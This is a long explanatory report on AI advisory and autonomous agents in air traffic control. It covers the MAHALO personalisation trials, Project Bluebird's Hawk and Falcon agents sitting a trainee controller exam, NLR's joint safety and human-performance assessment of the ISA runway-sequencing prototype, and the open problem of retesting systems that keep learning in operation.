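The trials could not test whether controllers' trust was calibrated, because none of the nine combinations included deliberately wrong advice. High acceptance might therefore have come from sound judgement or over-reliance, and lower acceptance from better understanding or a distracting display. A trial with some faulty suggestions could have distinguished these explanations.

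Cocchioni and colleagues also describe ARTIMATION, a related project that tested explanations on 11 professional controllers and 10 students. Participants saw a solution alone, a heat map of possible solutions, or an account of the solution told as a story. The professionals were generally less optimistic than the students that the visual explanations would improve performance. Participants thought detail was more useful for planning than for urgent work. The guidelines suggest that in time-critical situations the controller may need to know only the separation that the advice will produce.

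### What would happen if the tool kept learning

MAHALO recorded how controllers solved conflicts before they had seen any advice. A tool in daily use could do this only until it started making suggestions, because each choice the controller made after that would partly be a response to them. If those choices became training data, the tool would learn from behaviour it had helped to produce.

Each round of training then moves the advice closer to what the controller already accepts. A system that learns in operation could complete many rounds in a shift, while one that learns only through version updates might take weeks for each round.

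The loop is slower than the mutual adjustment between pilot and controller in NASA's flight tests, and it might not produce anything as noticeable as an oscillation. The EU's AI Act has a rule about such feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn.

This is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. A controller handles 100 similar conflicts a week, and for each one the tool suggests one of two safe solutions. A short turn adds 2 miles to the flight, and a wide turn, her usual choice, adds 5. She accepts 60 per cent of the suggested short turns and 90 per cent of the suggested wide ones. When she refuses a suggestion, she always makes a wide turn. The tool suggests 50 of each in the first week, and after that it suggests them in the same proportions as she accepted them the week before.

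In the first week she accepts 30 short turns and 45 wide ones, or 75 suggestions in total. Short turns make up 40 per cent of those, so the tool suggests 40 short turns the following week. The ratio of short to wide suggestions falls by a third every week.

| Week | Short turns suggested | Suggestions accepted | Average extra distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 4.10 miles |
| 2 | 40 | 78 | 4.28 miles |
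| 6 | 12 | 87 | 4.79 miles |
| 11 | 2 | 89 | 4.97 miles |

Acceptance rises from 75 to 89 per cent while the solutions become less efficient. Nobody has made an unsafe decision, and the controller's preferences haven't changed. If the company judged the tool by acceptance alone, it would see steady improvement. By week 11 the tool hardly ever suggests a short turn, so the controller has little chance to find out that she might like short turns, and the developers get almost no new data about them.

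The example assumes that her preferences stay the same, but advice can change what people do. CORDIS warns that personalised advice may drive controllers to solve a problem in a particular way. The suggestion becomes a reference point, whereas before, the controller would have looked at the traffic and worked out her own solution. The MAHALO tool also moved only one aircraft per conflict, although some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. Even if a tool with this limit kept learning, it could not suggest turning both aircraft, however often controllers did so, and they might gradually stop doing it.

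MAHALO did not measure any part of this loop over time, so the size of the effect in real use is unknown. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend checking personalised systems against performance targets even when controllers behave consistently. In the example, this would mean recording the extra distance as well as the acceptance rate, which would reveal the problem by the second week. Developers could also keep collecting some solutions that controllers make without advice, as MAHALO did in its first session.

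Ignoring controllers' responses would also be a mistake. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, when the full explanation was displayed, both groups of controllers reduced the separation that the optimal model had aimed for. That target was about twice the usual minimum, so they may have been correcting a poor choice by the designers. A nudge gives developers more information than a refusal because it records the direction and size of the change, but it doesn't record the reason.

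*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a more deliberate way to collect reasons. Controllers would review the plans of an experimental AI agent called Mallard during its evaluation, and either accept a plan or suggest a strategy they prefer. Because Mallard displays how it classified the conflict and which strategy it chose, they could criticise its reasoning as well as the result. The developers would use the replies to extend Mallard's library of strategies. This takes controllers' time, but they would know they were teaching the system and wouldn't be responsible for live traffic while doing it.

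### Should advice fit one person?

The best argument for personalized advice is that a controller can check a familiar solution quickly. When she uses an advisory tool, she has to read its suggestion and compare it with her own plan, in addition to finding a solution herself. CORDIS notes that past research found advisory systems could add to people's tasks for this reason. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because the solutions didn't match their way of working. In a busy sector, a good solution that the controller accepts at once may be better than a slightly shorter route that she has to think about.

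The evidence that controllers accept such advice more quickly or willingly comes from MUFASA and the Swedish trials. It does not extend to workload, on which MAHALO's results are too weak to support a conclusion. Stefano Bonelli, the project's coordinator, reports in CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* that controllers favoured advice in line with their own solutions but were less keen to accept every suggestion without inspecting it.

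However, a tool that copies a controller can also copy her mistakes and inefficient habits. Cocchioni and colleagues accept that imitating one person may make the whole system perform worse. MAHALO did not score the quality of controllers' solutions, so it gives no figure for how often this happens. The inconsistency it found is a separate problem. If a controller solves the same conflict three ways in six attempts, a personal model may learn to repeat a choice that mattered little to her.

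Copying also makes the tool less useful as a check on the controller. Suppose, for illustration, that she overlooks a nearby third aircraft in 1 of every 100 conflicts. If the tool makes the same mistake at the same rate but independently of her, both will miss the aircraft in 1 of 10,000 conflicts. If the tool copies her mistakes exactly, both will miss it in 1 of 100. MAHALO provides no direct evidence on this, because its conflicts involved only two aircraft and its advice contained no deliberate errors.

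The timing of advice affects how independently the controller can check it. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do, to avoid interrupting a plan she has already made. But she then has no answer of her own to compare with the tool's suggestion. If the suggestion also looks like her usual work, she has even less reason to examine it closely.

A tool could gain some of the benefit of personalisation without personalising everything. It could detect conflicts in the same way for everyone, rule out unsafe solutions, and use the controller's preferences only to choose among the rest. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust a few settings, above all the separation margin, in a system that otherwise tries to find the best solution. Setting the margin directly would also prevent it from changing unnoticed, which could happen if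 the tool inferred it from the controller's clicks. MAHALO did not test a margin set by the controller. Renkhoff, Ternus and Guleria (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*, still treat the balance between personal advice and efficient traffic as a subject for further research.

Personal settings would also complicate the change of shift. Suppose the outgoing controller prefers 6 miles of separation and her replacement prefers 9. He takes over aircraft that are already turning to pass 6 miles apart, and he may want to turn them further while he is still getting to know the traffic. If the tool switches to his settings when he logs in, its advice changes just as he takes over, but if it keeps hers, he gets advice fitted to her preferences.

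No MAHALO run included a handover between controllers, and Cocchioni and colleagues' guidelines do not discuss one. The closest evidence is indirect. Controllers whose preferred separation was far from the tool's target sometimes changed it by two or three miles, so a replacement controller might also change inherited settings. The outgoing controller could mention a separation margin in her handover briefing, but she might not know what habits a neural network had learned from her over several months.

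## Testing AI controllers with human examiners in Project Bluebird

The MAHALO trials recorded whether controllers accepted a tool's advice, but nobody assessed whether the advice was good controlling. In Project Bluebird, instructors assessed the controlling of AI agents using an exam for trainee controllers. The project is a partnership between NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its agents control simulated en-route traffic by themselves, giving aircraft the same turn, climb and descent instructions that a human controller would.

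Neither of the two agents that took the exam learned during operation. Engineers rewrote parts of one agent between two sittings seven months apart, so the change was most like a version update.

### The digital twin

The agents work in a digital twin, a simulation of real airspace built from recorded data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how it reproduces the high-altitude sectors that NATS runs from its London centre, using records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user chooses a sector for the agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. When one enters the agent's sector, the simulator takes over and the aircraft follows the agent's instructions. The agent receives a wind forecast but no data on the actual wind moving the aircraft.

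Two aircraft of the same type seldom descend in the same way, because their weights differ and so do their pilots' habits. The industry's standard model predicts a single descent for each type. The twin corrects that model's figures for drag and speed with patterns learned from recorded flights. For drag, the correction has the form

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here D is the drag at altitude h, and μ is its average over the recorded flights. Each φ is a typical way flights differ from that average, and each α sets how much a given flight differs in that way. The program draws new values of α for every simulated flight, so two Boeing 737s with identical instructions will descend a little differently.

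To check the model, the team set every α to zero, which gives the most likely descent, and compared the result with a week of real 737-800 descents. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, against 1,009 for the standard model. An error of 566 feet per minute would still put an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height within two minutes. The test week was in July 2019, within the three months that supplied the training data, according to Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model predicts later traffic. Keane and colleagues set out the evidence needed for each part of the twin, and say they do not yet claim that it has met the standard.

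The exam exercises use a separate model that copies the training college's simulator, in which aircraft perform predictably. The team fed trainees' recorded instructions into the twin and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. Instructors thought that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the three exam exercises, the average errors were no more than 0.26 nautical miles and 37 feet. In one exercise, about 8 per cent of aircraft exceeded the limits, and the team checked by hand that these larger errors had not created or removed a conflict.

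### Hawk, Falcon and the other agents

Engineers based the rules for an agent called Hawk on training materials, instructors' comments and interviews with controllers. Hawk works through a decision tree. Some of its rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising height sooner.

Falcon, which has no such rules, represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and heights, tries many variations, and moves towards the ones that score better for safety and efficiency. It searches for a new plan for the current traffic and does not learn from past traffic.

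Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents, including at least one trained by reinforcement learning, but only Hawk and Falcon took the exam in 2025. The published results therefore include no agent that learned its behaviour from data.

### Adapting the exam

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, based their tests on the five-month basic course that every new NATS trainee takes. Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take an exam with exercises they have not seen. The agents could run the practice exercises any number of times, but the team kept the exam exercises hidden.

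The college marks trainees on six competencies. After a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, the team kept four for testing machines: safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and coordination (delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height). They left out communication and "human factors", which covers a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

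The agents also had an easier task than trainees in some respects. Agreements with neighbouring sectors were already fixed for them. They sent instructions as text and could address several aircraft at once, whereas a trainee has to speak to one aircraft at a time over the radio. A pass would therefore have meant less for an agent than for a person, and even a trainee who passes goes on to advanced training rather than live traffic.

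Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises while a college instructor watched. The instructor graded each competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and explained the grades in a written report. A certified assessor then read the reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate had to be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There was no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error was unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors could.

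The team had at least seven instructors independently grade the same 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, to find out whether instructors mark machines consistently. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. This is well above chance, and they agreed as well about machines as about people. But they still differed somewhat, so a one-step change in a grade on a single exercise might come from the examiner rather than the agent.

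### What the examiners found

| Agent and sitting | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit a fixed requirement of every plan. It did worse than Hawk on controlling because it tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches.

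In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit heights, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. A computer could have counted these misses, but the assessor also noted that Hawk had not tried to make the aircraft circle while it descended, and that its short-term plans did not always account for the whole sector. Engineers then changed the rules so that Hawk would find conflicts earlier, position aircraft in advance and give more priority to exit heights. In August, every aircraft left at the right height, and the assessor saw evidence of forward planning.

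The assessor failed both agents on safety because they had not *ensured* separation, even though neither let two aircraft get closer than the minimum. A simple count of separation losses would have missed this problem. Hawk's report listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

Suppose aircraft A is at 30,000 feet and needs to climb to 36,000, and aircraft B will cross its path at 34,000. An agent predicts that A will climb through B's level while the two are still 8 miles apart, and clears A straight to 36,000 feet. If the prediction is right, no loss of separation is counted. But if A's pilot responds late or the aircraft climbs slowly, A could reach 34,000 feet just as the paths cross. The college teaches trainees to stop A at 33,000 feet until it has passed B, so that the two aircraft stay apart even if the controller can't reach either of them again.

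Developers can use a criticism like this to improve how they score agents. Keane and colleagues list a "technical safety" measure that allows for large errors in each predicted path and checks that the aircraft would stay apart without further instructions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard, another of the project's agents, which would test its plans against 15 minutes of lost radio contact before acting on them. Software may be able to find a fault without examiners once they have described it, but examiners are harder to replace for finding faults that nobody has described yet.

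*Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic service providers, gives a different explanation for one agent's failure. Richard Cannon, who leads research on AI and digital twins at NATS, blamed processing power, not the agent's logic. The team had limited how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and its long-term planning suffered. If Cannon is right, faster code or a faster computer could change what an agent does without any change to its rules, and its supervisors might not think of that as an update. Processing power does not explain Hawk's improvement, however, which followed changes to its logic.

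### Making the agents' plans visible

The project has also tried to show controllers why an agent acts as it does. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. When a controller selected a flight, the display circled the "relevant aircraft", those that limited what the agent could safely do with that flight. For Falcon, the display also drew the planned paths. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a list of instructions it had already given.

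The circles helped the controllers diagnose some mistakes. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the speed difference was only 12 knots. At that rate, two aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to close to 5 miles, and the controllers thought the slower one had never been relevant. In another case, Hawk kept steering a flight that could have returned to its own route, and the controllers couldn't work out why, even with the display. They found Falcon's fuller display useful but said it was "a lot to interpret".

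Seeing the plans did not make the controllers trust the agents, because the plans often fell short of the controllers' own standards. One controller described becoming steadily more negative about an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust through such experience. But a controller who learned in January 2025 that Hawk planned too late would have been too sceptical of it in August, when its planning had improved.

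A display might reveal such a change if the new version circled different aircraft or drew longer plans. The evidence for this is thin because the findings are preliminary and the controllers were watching, not managing traffic themselves. Keane and colleagues also note that which aircraft count as relevant depends on the agent and needs checking for each agent. An update could therefore make the explanation wrong as well as change the behaviour.

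### How people stay qualified

If Hawk had passed in August, the result would have applied only to the version that took the exam. Human controllers also change after they qualify, and aviation does not rely on their exam results for the rest of their careers. They have to work regularly, take refresher training (particularly for rare emergencies) and pass periodic competence checks. They also retrain when their procedures or equipment change significantly.

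Periodic checks suit people because most skills fade gradually, and colleagues may notice before the next check is due. A software update can change an agent overnight in every sector that uses it, so a yearly check could come months too late. A frozen agent keeps its ability to handle an emergency it hasn't seen for a year, and needs periodic checks mainly because the traffic around it may have changed. For an update, a better comparison is the retraining that people receive whenever their equipment changes, regardless of when their next periodic check is due.

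*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a hypothetical case study based on Bluebird, describes a frozen agent that has passed the exam and now advises a controller in live traffic. The safeguards include continuous monitoring and periodic reviews by human assessors, but the case study does not specify how the assessors should judge the agent's continuing competence. Regulators face a similar question when they consider recurrent certification, in which a system would have to requalify at intervals.

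### Retesting an agent after an update

Hawk had a full retest, which is the best way to catch side effects across all four competencies. But three exercises last only 90 minutes in total. If an update introduced a fault that appeared, on average, once in 20 hours of controlling, a 90-minute exam would have about a 7 per cent chance of revealing it. The exercises include many difficult conflicts, so the chance should be higher for faults in common types of conflict, but a retest can't reveal a fault in situations that the exercises leave out.

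A hidden exam also becomes less useful with repetition. Engineers learn exactly what went wrong from the examiners' reports, and they may fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. Keane and colleagues mention 12 versions of the exam exercise, which is enough for only four sittings if each uses three. The project is developing a way to generate new scenarios with a language model, though controllers would still have to check the more complicated ones.

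Testing only the changed behaviour would take less of the examiners' time but could miss side effects. For example, Hawk's engineers made it position aircraft earlier. A test of planning might show that this worked but miss an aircraft that had turned early into the path of another. A retrained neural network may have no separate part to test.

Engineers could use the twin to look for side effects by running the old and new versions through the same scenarios and asking examiners to review only the cases where the versions differ. The twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 1,000 hours of traffic would take 20 hours. However, software would have to choose which differences matter. If aircraft stayed apart under both versions, but only the old one had ensured that they would, a simple separation score would show no difference.

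An agent could also run silently beside a human controller. It would receive live traffic data and record the instructions it would have given, without sending them to pilots. Keane and colleagues say the project aims to carry out the first live trial of this kind. Aerospace America reported that the trial was planned for 2026. Silent running would expose a new version to real weather, missing data and unusual requests from pilots without putting anyone at risk.

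But during silent running, the aircraft would follow the controller's instructions, so the agent would never have to deal with the results of its own. Suppose the agent would have turned one aircraft left, but the controller climbs the other. That resolves the conflict, but nobody knows whether the left turn would have caused a new one. The digital twin could simulate the left turn, but the result would depend on the twin's accuracy. Silent running also can't show whether controllers would rely on the agent too much or whether fallback capacity would decline, because the controller is still doing all the work.

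Detecting rare faults this way takes a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that a random fault occurs less than once in 1,000 hours, the team would need about 3,000 hours without seeing it, which is 125 days of running day and night in one sector. If the developers issued a new version every month, no version would run for long enough, and an agent that learned in operation would be changing throughout those hours. A sensible programme would probably compare versions in the twin after every update, and keep full exams and long silent trials for larger changes.

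Updates to the twin can also change an agent's behaviour, even if the agent's own software stays the same, because agents can use the twin's predictions to choose their instructions. The project team expects the twin to adjust its predictions from live data in future, which would make it a system that learns in operation. Keane and colleagues assume for now that engineers can assess the twin and the agents separately, but they acknowledge that the combination may behave in ways that engineers could not predict from either assessment.

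### Is an exam for people fair or sufficient for machines?

An exam for people can be short because examiners know much about how people fail. If a trainee safely separates aircraft crossing at 60 and 90 degrees, an examiner can reasonably assume she would also manage at 75, but a neural network that passed the same two tests might not. Pepper and colleagues warn that agents trained on perfectly predictable flights may learn those exact paths and do badly with real flights. The exam would probably not reveal this fault, because aircraft in the college simulator also perform predictably.

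Carvell and colleagues' strongest evidence in reply is that examiners graded machines as consistently as people. This shows that examiners can agree about what they see, but not that the exercises bring out the errors machines are likely to make. Pepper and colleagues give a better answer by treating the exam as one test alongside others on real traffic. Keane and colleagues propose testing agents across different sectors, dates and seasons, keeping some data out of training, and adding storms and other unusual events. The hypothetical case study explicitly raises the question of whether the exam needs adapting for reinforcement learning, but leaves it open.

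Examiners might also mark a machine down for a safe solution because it looks strange to them, which could partly explain Falcon's low grades for controlling. But familiar technique is useful while a person supervises the agent. A controller who has to take over halfway through a plan needs to recognise it within seconds, which is harder when the path is efficient but unusual.

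## Assessing safety and human performance together in an arrival-sequencing system

The Project Bluebird exam tested agents that controlled traffic by themselves. When a controller supervises a system, safety also depends on the share of the system's errors that the controller catches. Learning can change both that share and the number of errors. If one team assesses the system and another assesses the controller, both may report an improvement even though the system and controller together perform worse.

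Researchers at NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, have published a method for assessing safety and human performance together. They tried it on a tool that helps tower controllers decide the order in which aircraft use a runway. The tool learned only before use, and the method does not yet extend to systems that keep learning.

### How fewer errors can leave more uncaught

In a hypothetical example, an advisory tool gives unsafe advice in 10 of every 1,000 advisories, and the controller misses 10 per cent of those errors. After learning, the tool gives unsafe advice in only 4 of every 1,000, but the controller now misses 30 per cent of the errors because they are rarer and look more plausible.

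| Per 1,000 advisories | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advisories | 10 | 4 |
| Share the controller misses | 10% | 30% |
| Errors she catches | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors nobody catches | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A safety team that measured the tool's new error rate but kept the old figure for the share of errors the controller misses would calculate 4 × 0.1, or 0.4 uncaught errors per 1,000. That looks like a fall of 60 per cent. A human-performance team might find that workload had fallen, that controllers understood the display and that they agreed with the tool more often. Both teams would pass the tool, although uncaught errors had risen by a fifth.

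Multiplying the two figures is valid, provided both describe the same version of the tool. But the safety team wrongly assumed that the controller's chance of missing an error did not depend on how often the tool made errors or what they looked like. It treated the tool and the controller as separate barriers, so that improving one would leave the other unchanged. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, warns that AI could make a system's barriers less independent, leaving it with fewer real barriers than it appears to have.

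The share of errors she misses can rise even if she stays just as attentive. Suppose seven of the original ten errors were obvious and she caught them all, while the other three were subtle and she missed one on average. If learning removes six of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, she still misses one error on average, but now it is one in four. The tool's error rate has fallen by 60 per cent, but she would have caught all the errors it no longer makes.

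The rise from 1.0 to 1.2 occurs because the controller checks less carefully now that errors are rare, and misses 40 per cent of the subtle ones instead of a third. A human-performance team could easily overlook this if it tested her with ten errors saved from the old version. Most of those errors were obvious, so she would miss 12 per cent of them, close to the original 10 per cent.

The controller would probably think the tool had become much better, because she used to catch nine errors in every 1,000 advisories and now catches fewer than three. She would also report fewer errors to the company, since she can't report those she hasn't noticed.

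Joint analysis can also reveal a benefit that separate assessments miss. If the new version flagged its uncertain outputs and she then missed only 5 per cent of its errors, uncaught errors would fall to 0.2 per 1,000, half the safety team's estimate. A pilot or another safeguard may also prevent an uncaught error from causing an accident. The 30 per cent in the example is an assumption, and a real assessment would have to measure it.

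### The NLR framework, step by step

*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes a cycle for assessing the AI together with the people, procedures, other equipment and working conditions around it. A project repeats this cycle as its design matures.

The case study is the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for Alicante airport in Spain, where arrivals and departures share one runway. A machine learning model predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. It learned from about 1,000 hours of training simulations containing roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. A conventional optimisation program then uses the predictions to work out the best order. ISA has not entered service at Alicante.

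Suppose a departure is due to take off between two arrivals, but the second arrival is approaching too fast. ISA moves that arrival ahead of the departure on the controller's display. The changed positions blink for ten seconds, and a short explanation appears. The controller accepts the change by clearing the aircraft in the new order over the radio. If she disagrees, she clears the departure first and ISA corrects the display. If she does nothing, the new order stays, so a change she never noticed looks the same as one she accepted.

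Before an assessment, the team determines how much the system does by itself, how mature it is, which areas of performance to examine and which of the regulator's objectives apply. ISA falls under EASA's Level 2A (cooperation). It can change the sequence on the display, but the controller keeps full authority over the aircraft.

The framework measures maturity on two nine-point scales. Technology readiness, developed by NASA, runs from basic principles at level 1 to successful operational use at level 9. Human readiness, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, measures whether the intended users can work with the technology in the intended setting. At level 9, an organisation systematically monitors how people and the system perform together in service. Stroeve and colleagues want projects to keep the two scales aligned. A tool with reliable software that only its designers have used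 would score much higher on technology readiness than on human readiness.

ISA's first prototype was at level 4 on both scales. The final prototype completed level 5. The team tested it under conditions in which it could have reached level 6, but the controllers' feedback showed that it needed more work.

The assessment covers ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and societal and environmental sustainability. The team rates each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and records two ratings if the evidence can't distinguish between them. For ISA, the team left out security and both kinds of sustainability.

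The assessment has seven steps. The team sets its objectives and criteria, describes the whole system, lists conditions that might vary, and builds critical scenarios from them. It then assesses each area in those scenarios and considers the results together. If the results are too uncertain to support a decision, the team improves its data or methods and assesses the areas again.

The scenarios combine safety and human performance in the same analysis. In one scenario, ISA moves a departure ahead of an arrival while the controller is distracted by something near the runway. She doesn't notice the change, is briefly confused by the new order, and clears the departure late. ISA's predicted landing time for the arrival may also be wrong.

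Suppose, using invented figures, that ISA predicts the arrival is 120 seconds away, and the departure needs 70 seconds after clearance to get clear of the runway. If the arrival is really 100 seconds away, there are 30 seconds to spare. If the prediction is right but the controller clears the departure 35 seconds late, there are 15. If both happen, the departure needs 105 seconds and has only 100, so the arriving crew has to abandon the landing and go around. A team that tested the prediction error and the delay separately would not have found this problem.

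The table lists the methods the project used for ISA and the effort that Stroeve and colleagues attribute to each.

| Method | What the project did | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scanning | An expert answered 108 questions about regulation, safety management and operations | 2 people, 1 day |
| User requirements analysis | Controllers and supervisors discussed the division of work and tried static displays | 10 people, 5 days |
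| Task analysis | Staff charted what the aircraft, ISA and the controller would be doing at each moment, and what the controller would believe | 4 people, 2 days |
| Hazard and operability study | A group went through the ways each step could go wrong | 7 people, 1 day |
| Heuristic evaluation | The design team compared ISA with 95 human factors requirements | 6 people, 1 day |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | Eight controllers worked with ISA in a tower simulator | 8 people, 90 days |
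| Responsibility, accountability and liability analysis | A company director answered 40 questions, several of them about a hypothetical incident | 2 people, 1 day |

### What the assessment of ISA found

In the hazard study, three tower controllers, a tower supervisor and two specialists used prompts such as "not done" and "other than" to imagine failures. They were not very worried that ISA might fail to detect a fast arrival, because the controller would change the sequence anyway, though perhaps late if she had come to rely on ISA. They considered a false alarm more serious. It could lead to a dangerous sequence and damage trust in the tool, and an overconfident controller might not recognise it as false.

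The group recommended trials in which ISA gives wrong advice, to find out whether controllers notice. By the end of the day, the group's members felt they could compensate for ISA's failures, but nobody had tested this. Data scientists did not take part, so the group examined what ISA displays and how a controller responds, but not how errors arise in the data or the model.

The main simulation took place in spring 2025, after the hazard study. Eight controllers, averaging nearly nine years' experience, each worked a long session with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They could use ISA or ignore it, and were interviewed afterwards. They liked ISA's explanations and found it useful as an extra safety net. They also found it somewhat too cautious and asked for faster updates, earlier explanations and a clearer meaning for its blinking alerts.

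Neither the ISA simulation nor MAHALO's trials tested whether controllers would catch the system's errors. ISA's error rate in real traffic is also unknown, because its model learned from simulated flights and may not handle unusual winds or military aircraft. Both numbers used in the illustrative calculation are therefore unavailable for ISA.

Stroeve and colleagues rated the safety of the first prototype as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, then narrowed the rating to acceptable or tolerable for the final one. As positive evidence, they cite controllers finding ISA useful for spotting conflicts early. But they note that controllers might miss a sequencing error, which could contribute to a runway incursion, an aircraft being on the runway when it shouldn't be. Until someone tests this, ruling out an unacceptable rating seems premature. They present the ratings as illustrative, so this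 is less serious than it would be in an application for approval.

Responsibility and liability could still be unacceptable. The controller might be liable after an accident whether she followed wrong advice or rejected good advice. The company had not defined what ISA's developers would be responsible for.

The ISA team and its management accepted all the design changes recommended in the assessment. These included showing how certain ISA's advice is, using data from real operations for its arrival predictions, teaching controllers when the advice is less reliable, and having controllers work regularly without ISA to preserve their skills. ISA could not move on to testing in a working tower while these changes were outstanding.

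Considering the areas together also showed that an improvement in one could cause problems in another. Controllers work differently, and some thought ISA would be more efficient if it adapted to them. But a controller who had adjusted ISA to allow smaller margins might be more likely to be blamed after an accident, and colleagues with different settings might find it harder to work together. MAHALO's trials could not have revealed either problem because they focused on whether individual controllers accepted advice.

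### Later changes to the system

The NLR framework covers only systems that do not change their own behaviour in use. Stroeve and colleagues explain that a system learning in operation would have no stable configuration to assess during design, so its designers would have to assess the company's future ability to track the effects of learning and keep them acceptable. The researchers expect this analysis to be complex and uncertain, and leave it to future research.

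This exclusion matters for ISA because some of its users' requests suggest a need for learning in operation. Early focus groups produced a requirement for controllers to give ISA real-time feedback "for continuous learning and adjustment". After the 2025 simulation, the assessment concluded that ISA would have to learn from each controller's way of working to become more efficient. If the developers added such learning, ISA would fall outside the scope of the framework used to assess the prototype.

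Version updates fit the framework better, because each new version can go through the cycle again. Stroeve and colleagues suggest repeating the hazard study as a design matures and logging each hazard and whether its remedy worked. But they do not specify how large an update must be for a company to repeat the assessment, and they acknowledge that the later readiness levels need more methods of their own.

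The company director in the responsibility analysis said that each new set of training data would have to pass a checklist or benchmark, including simulation, to make sure it had not caused anomalies. This is a sensible check on the tool, but the illustrative update would have passed it, because it cut unsafe advice from 10 to 4 per 1,000. To find the problem, the company would also have to test controllers with the kinds of errors the new version makes.

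### HUCAN and the gap between guidance and research

NLR developed its framework during HUCAN, a European project on approving highly automated air traffic systems. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe the project's broader method, which they call certification-aware design. A team using this method identifies the regulator's objectives at the start and returns to them in every assessment cycle. Research teams have often developed a concept into a realistic prototype before dealing with the regulator, and only then discovered that evidence was missing or the design had to change.

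One of EASA's objectives is that a system should tolerate its users' errors. ISA's developers turned this into a requirement that ISA keep recommending sequences after a controller changes the order by hand. They could then test this in simulation, where all the controllers agreed that ISA adapted properly to their decisions.

HUCAN also compared EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 with SESAR's handbook for European air traffic research projects. European developers may have to follow both. The team compared how they treat operational concepts, safety, security, ethics and human factors, using a checklist that covered aims, documents, the people involved and timing.

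Lanzi and colleagues found that SESAR has a mature process for human factors, with practical tools for each stage of development, while EASA's guidance is more specific about AI but has no standard methods for assessing human factors. On safety, EASA lets developers define their own measures for each application, while SESAR gives projects a fixed set of indicators.

The comparison found that SESAR has no direct counterpart to learning assurance, EASA's process for showing that the training data and the resulting model are sound. HUCAN's toolbox also has no methods for learning assurance, because the project judged that others had already developed enough of them.

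This gap affects joint assessment. In the illustrative example, learning assurance would help establish the tool's error rate, and a human factors process would help establish how many errors the controller misses. A research project that followed only SESAR's handbook might produce a lot of evidence about its controllers but little about how its model behaves outside the training data. Lanzi and colleagues suggest adding measures of trust and human–AI teamwork to SESAR's assessments, which could then count as evidence for EASA's objectives.

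The comparison is preliminary and does not cover EASA's detailed certification specifications. A group of experts, including EASA staff, found it useful. Developers in the group also thought the assessment method was sound, but they expected it to be hard to apply and asked for practical instructions. Their approval is encouraging, but no one can tell whether the method prevents late redesigns until a project has gone through the whole process.

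### The HAIKU requirements and trials

ISA came from HAIKU, an EU-funded project that developed six AI applications for aviation. Kirwan, who also co-wrote the NLR framework, reviewed seven decades of human factors research, from cockpit layout to teamwork training, and asked what would have to change when people work with AI. He then drew up 165 human factors requirements for designers of aviation AI systems, covering eight areas: human-centred design, roles and responsibilities, making sense of the AI's output, communication, teamwork, errors and failures, training, and the organisation's readiness.

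The project later put the requirements, by then 180 of them, into a web application. After the first simulator trial, ISA's designers went through 95 of them with human factors specialists. They found that ISA gave no estimate of its uncertainty and did not show which data it had ignored. They chose not to display the trade-offs behind its advice because busy controllers would not have time to consider them.

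They also postponed the questions on training and organisational readiness because ISA was not mature enough. This was reasonable at the time, but training and readiness become especially important once a tool starts to change in service, and they are easy to neglect if the project ends at the prototype stage.

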